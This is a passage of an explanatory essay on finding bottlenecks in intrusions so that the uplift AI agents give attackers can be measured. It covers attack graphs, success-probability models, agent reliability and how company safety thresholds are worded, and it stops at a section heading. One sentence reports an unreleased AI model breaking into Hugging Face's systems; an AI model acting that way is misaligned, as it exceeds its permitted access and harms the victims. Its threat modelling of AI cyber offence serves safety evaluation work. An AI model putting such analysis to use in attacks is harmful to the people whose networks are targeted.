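# Finding the Bottlenecks in Cyberattacks to Measure Uplift from AI Agents

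## Intrusion steps, bottlenecks and uplift

An intrusion is a cyberattack in which someone gets into a computer network without permission and uses that access to steal records, spy, or lock up files and demand money to unlock them. Some cyberattacks are not intrusions, such as flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline, which doesn't require getting inside. Intrusions take more work because the attacker has to get in, work out where they are in the network, and reach what they came for, usually without anyone noticing.

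AI models can now do some of that work. Most tests in this field concern agents, which are AI models that act over many turns by running tools and reading the results, so they can notice when an attempt fails and try something else. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, citing security analyses by AI companies. It is harder to establish how much difference the AI makes. An agent may excel at one step of an intrusion without making the attacker more likely to succeed, if a different step was holding them back. Measuring the difference therefore requires knowing which steps hold attackers back.

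### The steps of an intrusion

A company's network consists of many machines and accounts, and most accounts give access to only a small part of it. Suppose an attacker obtains the password to a receptionist's laptop. They now have a foothold, meaning access to one machine or account inside the network. To steal the payroll database, they still have to find the machine that holds it, get hold of an account with permission to open it, reach that machine from the laptop and copy the data out. Each step depends on something an earlier step produced. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on one simulated corporate network where the full attack takes 32 steps. There is often more than one route to the attacker's goal, and security researchers map the possible routes through a given network in attack graphs.

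The best-known way to divide up an intrusion is the kill chain, a description of an attack as an ordered series of stages. The term comes from military targeting. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin applied it to intrusions in 2011, with seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker chooses a target and learns about it.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker prepares the harmful file or program.
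3. **Delivery.** The attacker gets it to the target.
4. **Exploitation.** The attacker takes advantage of a weakness so that their code runs there.
5. **Installation.** The attacker makes the access last.
6. **Command and control.** The attacker opens a channel for directing the compromised machine from a distance.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker does what they came to do, such as stealing or destroying data.

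Hutchins and his colleagues wrote for defenders, and their central point was that an attacker has to complete every stage of the chain, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. But six of the seven stages concern getting into the network and staying there, and nearly everything the attacker then does inside it falls into the seventh.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, compiled from reports of real attacks. Its main headings are tactics, which are goals that an attacker may pursue during an attack. In 2025 the part covering company networks had 14 tactics.

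| Tactic | The attacker's purpose |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource development | Acquire the accounts, machines or tools that the attack will need |
| Initial access | Get a first foothold in the network |
| Execution | Run the attacker's own code there |
| Persistence | Keep the access despite restarts and password changes |
| Privilege escalation | Gain wider permissions |
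| Defense evasion | Avoid detection |
| Credential access | Obtain account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out |
| Lateral movement | Get from one machine to another |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and control | Communicate with the compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | Take data out of the network |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

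Attackers don't necessarily follow the tactics in the order the table lists them. They may skip one, pursue several at once, or repeat the same few on every new machine.

AI companies have adopted both schemes from defenders. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to write out the kill chain for each threat that worries them and mark the stages where an attacker would need AI help or gain a lot from it.

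### Capability and uplift

Much of the public evidence comes from tests of capability, meaning what a model can do under controlled conditions. The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can safely attempt a whole attack, with one step leading to the next. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that they may lack the defenders who would be looking for an intruder in a real company.

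Scores on such tests can rise fast. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to company figures in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This is a big jump in capability, but it is much less clear how much it would help somebody trying to break into a hospital. The newly solved puzzles may resemble work that attackers already do with free tools, and the exercise may leave out the steps where real attempts fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may also have been trained on published solutions. Puzzles also come with an explicit goal, whereas a real attacker often has to work out what to target.

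Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's results compared with the same attacker without it. To measure it, researchers need a baseline, which is the cost, success rate or harm they would expect without AI. For example, if 20 of 100 beginners complete a task with a search engine and ordinary tools, and 35 of 100 similar beginners complete it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If experts complete the task 95 times in 100 with or without the same model, their uplift is zero. The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, called an uplift study, in which researchers give AI to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results.

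So a model may score very well on tasks that never held anyone back, yet provide little uplift. A weaker model that can't carry out an intrusion alone may still provide uplift by getting a person past the one point where they were stuck.

The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Most company policies focus on low-skilled attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally leave out the skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most damage. Such groups may gain less from AI right away. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a small uplift for thousands of beginners with a large uplift for one group planning a large attack, a question that test scores don't help answer.

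### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is a step or stage that limits the whole attack, but a step can do this in more than one way, and people who use the word don't always say which they mean. The Frontier Model Forum's report, for instance, uses it for the steps that most obstruct an attacker. The report also raises the concern that AI will reduce the labour or cost of attacks along the whole kill chain, and the steps that account for most of the labour or cost may not be the ones that most obstruct an attacker.

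"Bottleneck" can mean the step most likely to fail, the step that costs the most or takes the longest, or the step that every attack route has to pass through.

Suppose a wedding is held on a small island. Most guests come by night train, which takes nine hours and almost always arrives on time. They have eight minutes to catch the only bus to the harbour, and one in three misses it. The ferry from the harbour takes twenty minutes and almost always sails. A few guests drive to the harbour instead, but they take the same ferry because there is no bridge.

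The change from train to bus is the step most likely to fail, the train ride is the longest step, and the ferry is the step every route includes. A faster train would let the guests sleep longer, but just as many of them would miss the bus. If the bus driver waited ten more minutes, the share of train passengers who reach the wedding would rise from about two-thirds to nearly all. A better ferry would make almost no difference, since the present one already works, but if the ferry company cancelled the crossing, nobody would reach the wedding.

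AI help with the step of an intrusion that is most likely to fail raises the share of attempts that succeed. Help with the slowest or most expensive step lets the attacker make more attempts, each with the same chance of success as before. In their model of harm, Anterola and colleagues separate increases in the number of attacks, the chance that each one succeeds, and the damage that a successful one does. The step that every route has to pass through matters most to the defender, who can stop all the routes there, but AI help with that step adds little for an attacker who already gets through it easily.

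Which part of an attack is the bottleneck also depends on how finely someone divides the attack. Suppose one stage is a single step with an 80% chance of success, and another has ten steps, each with a 95% chance once the previous ones have succeeded. The first stage contains the weakest step, but the second stage is weaker overall because the attacker gets through all ten steps only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Anyone who calls exploitation "the bottleneck" should therefore say whether they mean a step or a stage, and in which of the three senses.

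Removing one bottleneck also turns another step into the bottleneck. Once the bus driver agrees to wait, some other part of the journey becomes the most likely to go wrong, and further help with the bus makes no difference.

### Why developers want to know

Developers find it hard to decide which security requests a model should refuse, because the skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) addresses this problem. The company's generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals who qualify can apply for access with fewer blocks.

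Better knowledge of bottlenecks might let developers refuse requests more selectively. If AI help with a step barely changes an attacker's prospects, refusing that help deprives defenders of it and protects hardly anyone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers focus their safety work on the steps that most obstruct attackers, and it proposes "bottleneck assessments" of whether a model does certain tasks much better than other available resources. The tasks are planning an attack, discovering a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a "zero-day"), writing complex malware, gaining wider permissions inside a system, and carrying out an autonomous attack on a well-defended target.

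The list is reasonable, but it mixes different kinds of items. The last item is an entire attack, so a model that fails it could be failing at any step. Discovering unknown flaws is also among the things defenders most want help with, so developers may be reluctant to block a step like this even if it is correctly identified as a bottleneck.

### How companies word their thresholds

The same question comes up in AI companies' safety policies. Most of these policies contain thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do, or what harm it must make possible, before the company applies stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the cyber thresholds mostly cover two kinds of model: those that enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and those that carry out whole attacks without human involvement.

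Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The wording leaves open which sense of bottleneck OpenAI intends, though "scaling" suggests cost and time. On that reading, a model that let one criminal group run fifty attacks for the price of one would qualify even if no single attack became more likely to succeed. It is less clear whether a model would qualify if it roughly doubled the success rate of a few expert attackers but saved them no work.

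A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raises a related objection. It calls the High level vague and expresses concern that the level requires automation, when AI could massively strengthen human attackers well before it automates anything. The concern seems fair, although OpenAI's sentence introduces its two examples with the word "including", so strictly a model could remove a bottleneck in some other way and still count. It is unclear whether OpenAI would apply the sentence that broadly.

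The level above High is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. In August 2026 it determined that its coming Astra system might have reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework, after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Those ratings are therefore based on the April 2025 wording, and later versions may differ.

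Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), by contrast, a model crosses the cyber threshold when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI. The same version introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some other risks, but not for cyber.

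Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's thresholds capability-based and Google's outcome-based, and conclude that a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. For example, a model might automate attacks that criminals already carry out cheaply with other software, so that the total harm hardly changes. The Frontier Model Forum, however, classes the same Google threshold as a capability threshold, and Google itself calls its levels capability levels. Google's wording is closer to what people care about, but harder to check, because a test score alone can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators would also need to estimate the harm with and without AI.

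When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold, it may also consider what other companies' public models can already do and how well protected they are. Against this second baseline, a release might add little risk even if the model provided large uplift compared with a world without generative AI.

The wording varies just as much among the other large developers. The entries below for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft follow the Frontier Model Forum's survey and were current in January 2026.

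| Company | What a model must do to cross the threshold | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or attack hardened targets in new ways from a broad goal | None |
| Google (April 2026) | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
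| Anthropic (July 2026) | No cyber threshold in its main policy | None |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network from end to end, exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or enable fraud that does widespread economic damage | None |
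| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully help a low- to medium-skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | None |

These policies depend heavily on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "sufficient". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much, which makes it hard to compare one company's conclusions with another's.

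The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a category for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but the company had not decided where the threshold lay or which safeguards it would require. Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, without having settled either point. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues object that Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities without committing in this policy to act on the results.

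That is a fair description of the policy, but Anthropic also publishes a separate compliance framework, under a California law on frontier AI, that covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating what models can do. The blocks on cyber work in its general models are in place whether or not the main policy has a cyber threshold.

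## How single steps combine into a complete attack

How much an attacker gains from help with one step depends on how that step fits into the rest of the attack. The attacker may need the step every time or may be able to bypass it, and the other steps may be so unreliable that help with this one makes little difference. Security researchers mapped these dependencies in the 1990s, mainly so that defenders could decide where to spend their money.

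### Attack trees

The simplest of these maps is the attack tree. In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains it using a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are ways to do it, such as picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting the safe open. Each of these is a smaller goal with its own branches. Most branching points are OR nodes, where any one branch is enough. At an AND node, the attacker needs all the branches. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker has to listen and get the owner to say it aloud.

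The analyst then gives each of the lowest branches a value, such as its cost, and works upwards. An AND node costs as much as all its branches combined, since the attacker has to pay for all of them. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since a sensible attacker picks that one.

In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs and make threats for that amount instead.

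Likewise, making one method cheaper for an attacker may not lower the cost of the whole attack. If a new tool cuts the cost of making threats from $60,000 to $30,000, a $20,000 bribe is still the cheapest way in.

Schneier's longer example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Debates about its security mostly focused on the length of the encryption key, although there were much easier ways to read somebody's messages than breaking the encryption. Schneier compares a longer key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. He also points out that the analyst has to decide who the attacker is before drawing conclusions from the tree. Bored graduate students probably won't resort to blackmail, so the analyst can ignore that branch unless the possible attackers also include organised crime.

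### Attack graphs

Trees are awkward for describing attacks on computer networks because an intruder may start on one machine, move to two others, then return to the first with wider permissions and go in another direction. Phillips and Swiler (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, criticized fault trees, the engineering diagrams that attack trees resemble, for this reason. Fault trees also can't represent an attacker who tries several times, or steps that only work at a particular moment.

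Their alternative was the attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the attack, which covers the machines the attacker has reached, their permissions there and what they have changed so far. Each line is a single action that leads from one state to another, labeled with a number such as its chance of success, average duration or cost. Any path from the starting point to the goal is a possible attack. The proposed software would build the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker, so a novice and an expert would have different graphs for the same network.

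Phillips and Swiler expected the numbers to come from expert opinion, records of past attacks and experiments, and not to be very accurate. They therefore looked for every route that was nearly as good as the best one. This seems wise for AI evaluation too, because if an attacker has five routes of about the same quality, help with a step that appears in only one of them probably changes little.

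Drawing such graphs by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss a route. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They used model checking, in which software searches every state a system can reach. The graphs grow quickly. Their first example had two target machines, four kinds of action and 101 reachable states. When they added two more machines, four more actions and some further weaknesses, the graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 lines, and the software took two hours to build it.

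### Critical sets

Sheyner and his colleagues also wanted to know which steps a defender would have to remove to make the attack impossible. They call a set of steps critical if every route to the goal uses at least one of them. A critical set is minimal if restoring any one of its steps would reopen a route, and minimum if no smaller critical set exists. A minimal set can be much bigger than a minimum one, so a defender with a small budget wants a minimum set.

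An analyst can easily check whether a given set of steps is critical by deleting them from the graph and looking for a surviving route. Finding the smallest critical set is much harder, because each step added to the graph doubles the number of possible sets, and no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the graph grows. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing therefore propose a shortcut. The software repeatedly removes the step that appears in the most remaining combinations of steps that reach the goal, until no route is left. The resulting set isn't always the smallest, but they prove a limit on how much larger it can be.

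In the small example, three of the four kinds of action were indispensable. The intruder could do without the fourth, but only by taking a route that set off the alarm. Whether the fourth is also indispensable therefore depends on what counts as success. An intruder who has to stay hidden needs it, but one who only has to reach the machine does not.

### A hard step with a way around it

Consider a graph with five steps, A to E, and two routes to the goal:

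- A, then B, then E
- A, then C, then D, then E

Suppose B is extremely difficult and C and D are both fairly easy. Attackers who can't do B can go through C and D instead, so B doesn't hold them back even though it is the hardest of the five steps. A test made up of tasks like B would only seem to measure what does. Removing A or E from the graph stops the attack, but removing B alone doesn't. The defender could also block both middle routes by removing B together with either C or D. Those pairs are minimal critical sets, but not minimum ones, since removing just A or just E is enough.

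An agent that masters B gives the attacker a shorter route to a goal they could already reach. This may save them some time, but the agent's score on B would overstate how much it helps them.

The bottleneck can change quickly. If the defender closes off C, every attack has to go through B, and B becomes the step that stops most attackers. Which step is the bottleneck therefore depends at least partly on the network and the time, and a general claim that some type of step is "the bottleneck" is a claim about what most networks are like.

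### Multiplying the required steps

If an attack has no alternative routes, its chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps:

P(attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is a step's conditional success probability, the chance that it succeeds given that all earlier required steps have succeeded. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for each type of attack in their model.

If an attack requires four steps with success chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, its overall chance of success is their product, 0.13, or about one attempt in eight. The table shows what would happen if an AI model made one step certain to succeed and left the others unchanged.

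| Step | Its chance of success | Whole attack if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 65% |
| 4 | 90% | 14% |

Perfecting step 1 barely changes the whole attack's chance of success, but raising step 3's success rate from 20% to 80% increases it from 13% to 52%.

All steps count equally in the formula, since doubling any one step's chance of success doubles the product. Step 3 stands out because it has more room to improve. A step that works 20% of the time can improve fivefold, while a step that works 90% of the time can improve by only about a ninth.

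Once step 3 reaches 80%, it is as strong as step 2, and no single step is clearly the weakest. Perfecting either one would raise the attack's chance of success to 65%, and going higher would require improving another step too.

The value of helping with one step also depends on the state of the others. Perfecting step 2 adds 3 percentage points to the original attack's chance of success. If step 3's success rate has already risen to 80%, the same help adds 13 points. An evaluator who measures the two kinds of help separately and adds the results will underestimate what a model can do for an attacker who gets both. For the same reason, help that does almost nothing for a beginner may be quite useful to an expert who has already solved the harder step.

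### Adding alternative routes

When an attacker has two ways of doing something, with chances p and q, the attempt fails only if both ways fail. The chance of success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two independent methods work 20% and 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 44%. Anterola and colleagues use this rule to calculate the chance of getting into a network, where an attacker might either deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw.

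Together, the two rules give the success rate of the whole attack in the graph with steps A to E. Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time, B 5%, C and D 90% each, and E 50%. The path through C and D works 81% of the time, and adding B as an alternative raises the success rate of the middle of the attack to 82%. The whole attack then succeeds about 37% of the time. If an AI model raises B's success rate tenfold, from 5% to 50%, the whole attack's rate rises from 37% to 41%. If the model instead raises E's from 50% to 75%, which would look much less impressive on a test, the whole attack's rate rises from 37% to 55%.

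The rule for alternatives holds only if the failure of one option doesn't make the other more likely to fail, and if the attacker can try both. The second condition is doubtful for an intruder who has to stay hidden, because a failed first attempt may give them away. An intruder who gets only one attempt does best to pick the option most likely to work, so the chance of success with the 20% and 30% options is 30% rather than 44%.

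Sheyner and colleagues did this kind of calculation for an intruder who has to avoid detection and always chooses the best available plan. Using detection rates invented for the example, they calculated that the intruder had a 20% chance of reaching the goal unnoticed. Adding a monitor on the connection between the two target machines cut this to 2.5%, while adding one on the final target cut it only to 16%. Both reduced figures account for the intruder changing plans in response, which a defender who studied only one route would miss.

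### Why long attacks are hard

The four-step attack had one obvious weak point, but an attack can also be hard without one. The simulated attack cited by Anterola and colleagues has 32 steps. If all 32 are required and equally reliable, a small change in the reliability of each step greatly changes the attack's chance of success.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
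| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

When an agent's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing the whole attack nearly quadruples, though a four-point gain would be easy to overlook in a set of test scores. Perfecting any single step in the 95% case would only raise the chance of completing the attack from 19% to 20%, so an evaluator could not sensibly call any one step the bottleneck. The attack is hard because it has many steps, and slightly better reliability on all of them helps the attacker more than perfecting one.

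Even if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a run without an error falls below half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The paper treats this only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error and success at one step may be related to success at another.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is always correct if they are conditional probabilities. Anterola and colleagues note that the formula is just the chain rule of probability and doesn't require the steps to be independent. But conditional probabilities are hard to get. Researchers usually have success rates from testing each step separately, and when they multiply those, they assume the steps are independent. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore correlation between stages in their own model.

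The success rate of a whole attack can depend heavily on whether its steps work against the same companies. If two steps each work against half of all companies, multiplying their success rates gives 25%. But if both work against the same badly run half, an attacker who gets past the first step is certain to get past the second, and the true figure is 50%. If they work against opposite halves, it is zero.

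Retries raise the same problem. Suppose the attacker in the four-step example can try step 3 five times. If each try has an independent 20% chance, at least one succeeds 67% of the time, and the whole attack's chance of success rises from 13% to 44%. But if the 20% means that only one company in five has the necessary weakness, retrying doesn't help, and the chance stays at 13%. Most real steps are probably somewhere between these cases. A failed try might also alert the defenders, after which later tries are less likely to succeed or never happen.

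There is some evidence that an AI agent's repeated attempts at the same task are partly correlated. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete, runs the same agent on the same task several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average score would suggest, and a calculation that treats retries as independent will tend to overstate how much they help.

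### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The 32-step calculation depends on how finely one divides the attack, which is partly arbitrary. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) avoided this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. He used METR's results and time estimates for 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The results fitted reasonably well with a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains.

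A constant failure rate gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on a day's work would succeed 25% of the time on two days' work. The task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is its half-life. To succeed 90% of the time, the agent needs tasks about a seventh as long as its half-life, and to succeed 99% of the time, it needs tasks about a seventieth as long. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one step or as six ten-minute steps.

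Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. From this, the model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord thought the good fit was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents at the time weren't very good at recovering from their mistakes. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task. Applying it to cyberattacks is a big extrapolation, partly because METR's tasks had no defender trying to catch the agent.

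Human results already looked different. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, but also that the pattern might just come from mixing people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the agents as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that fitted the results with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its extra parameter, k, equals 1 if the failure rate is constant, is below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on, and is above 1 if it rises. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model and typically around 0.6.

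With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed about 35% of the time on two-hour tasks, rather than 25%. It would do worse on short tasks, succeeding about 84% of the time on six-minute ones instead of 93%. If this carried over to cyberattacks, agents would complete long attacks more often than simple compounding implies. Ord warned, though, that very little can be concluded from the results about high reliability. METR's type of curve fits them slightly better than the Weibull curve does, and the two curves' estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of twenty.

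### The problem of mixed tasks

Zhao argues that we can't tell from curves like these whether the failure rate falls during a task. Long and short tasks in METR's collection are different tasks, and some are easier than others of the same length. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate across all tasks would give 25% on the two-hour tasks. The agent appears to become more reliable as it works because nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original article.

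Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. If the curve flattens because some tasks are easier, different runs of the same task should tend to agree, and they do. When Zhao accounted for these differences in difficulty, none of the main analyses showed a failure rate that clearly falls during a task. For several of the strongest models, the results suggested a rising rate, but that reading also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

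Zhao tested that assumption on two small open models, using long chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The first model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. The second model's success rate on 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when they were part of a 96-step task. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers the models had to read.

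The models were doing arithmetic rather than hacking, and they weren't acting as agents, but the result shows that a step can be harder inside a long task than it is alone. That is a problem for anyone who tests the steps of an attack separately and multiplies the scores. When Zhao gave the first model the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. An agent that starts halfway through a simulated attack, with the earlier steps already done correctly, might get a similar advantage.

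Results from longer agent tasks are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models succeeded on average 76% of the time on short tasks and 51% of the time on tasks about four times as long. This seems better than the 34% that compounding the average would predict, but averaging good and bad models flattens the curve, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does. At least one model, Qwen3 30B, did worse than compounding predicts, succeeding 22% of the time on the long tasks instead of 33%.

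*Beyond pass@1* attributes such shortfalls to errors that lead to further errors. That can't be the whole explanation if a single error ruins a task, because errors that cluster in some runs leave more runs without any. The paper's explanation would work if agents usually recover from a mistake in a short task but not in a long one. Alternatively, the early steps may get harder as tasks get longer, as in Zhao's experiments. One of the other models, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, which fits this second explanation.

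*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model" and not a confirmed law. It describes runs that tend to either go fine or go badly off course. The percentages for the 32-step attack therefore show how strongly length can matter, but the true figure for a given agent could be well above or below them. Finding out which requires tests on complete simulated attacks.

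### Recovering from errors

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that every error ends the attempt. Some errors do, such as one that gets the intruder thrown out of the network, but others only waste time. For example, an agent that misreads the result of a command can run it again if it notices the mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the effect of recovering from errors with a model in which an agent is on track, off track or has permanently failed. In one hypothetical example, an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step while on track, and a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step while off track. If it can never get back on track, it has about an 11% chance of not having failed permanently after 100 steps. If it makes errors at the same rate while on track but has a 50% chance at each off-track step of noticing and correcting the error,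 that chance rises to about 77%.

This suggests that the ability that limits an agent may not correspond to any step of the attack. A model could get no better at reconnaissance, exploitation or any other step in the kill chain, and still complete far more attacks because it has become better at detecting when something has gone wrong. An evaluation that scores each step once and stops at the first failure would not measure this improvement.

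### Time adds up

The durations of sequential steps add up, rather than multiplying as success rates do, so speeding up even the slowest step speeds up the whole attack by a smaller factor. If an attack has four sequential steps that take 10, 10, 60 and 20 hours, it takes 100 hours in total. An AI model that does the 60-hour step ten times faster cuts that step to 6 hours and the total to 46, which makes the whole attack slightly more than twice as fast. The same improvement on one of the 10-hour steps would only cut the total to 91 hours.

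This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer programs in 1967. If a part that takes up a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is 0.6 and s is 10, so the whole attack becomes about 2.2 times as fast. However fast the model gets at this step, the other three still take 40 hours, so the attack can never become more than 2.5 times as fast. After the tenfold improvement, the longest step is now the 20-hour one, and speeding up the original bottleneck further can save at most 6 hours.

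The calculation applies to steps that must be done in sequence. If the attacker can do two steps at the same time, speeding up the shorter one may not finish the attack sooner, although it still saves labour. Some delays, such as waiting for an employee to open a message, don't depend on the attacker's skill, and a faster agent can't shorten them much.

Help with speed and help with success can be compared by the hours of work per successful attack. In the earlier example, the four steps have success chances of 90%, 80%, 20% and 90%. If an attacker who fails at a step spends the full time on that step and then gives up, the average attempt takes 65 hours rather than 100, because many attempts end early. Since only 13% of attempts succeed, each success takes about 500 hours of work.

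| Change to the 60-hour step | Hours per attempt, on average | Chance of success | Hours per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 13% | 502 |
| Ten times faster | 26 | 13% | 202 |
| Success rate raised from 20% to 80% | 74 | 52% | 142 |

Both kinds of help make successful attacks much cheaper, but an evaluator who measured only the chance of success would see no effect from the first kind.

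### More attempts at the same success rate

In the original example, an attacker with 5,000 hours could make about 77 attempts and succeed about ten times. With the faster step, the attacker could make about 190 attempts in the same time and succeed about 25 times, although each attempt would be no more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds "efficacy uplift". Its risk models also count attackers separately from attempts per attacker, since AI could increase either.

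The number of attempts can also rise for reasons other than speed. If an agent can work unattended, the attacker's time matters much less, and the number of attempts depends mostly on how many copies of the agent they can afford to run. AI may also bring in people who would never have tried an attack without it. They may be less skilled than existing attackers, so the average success rate could fall while the damage grows. For example, 100 attempts with a 13% success rate produce 13 successful attacks, while 1,000 attempts with a 5% success rate produce 50.

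Making many attempts helps most when attackers don't care whom they hit, such as criminals looking for any company that will pay a ransom. If one attempt fails, they can move on to another target. An attacker who wants to enter a particular network gains less, because repeated attempts are likely to fail for the same reason and the defenders may notice them. Defenders may also respond to a wave of similar attacks by fixing the weakness behind them, which would lower every attacker's chance of success.

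## Measuring which stages cost attackers the most

The durations in the four-step example were made up. Real ones are hard to find because attackers don't report how long their work takes, and victims usually see only the last part of it. To learn which stages take the most effort, researchers have therefore asked security experts to estimate what each stage of an attack would cost.

### Pricing an attack stage by stage

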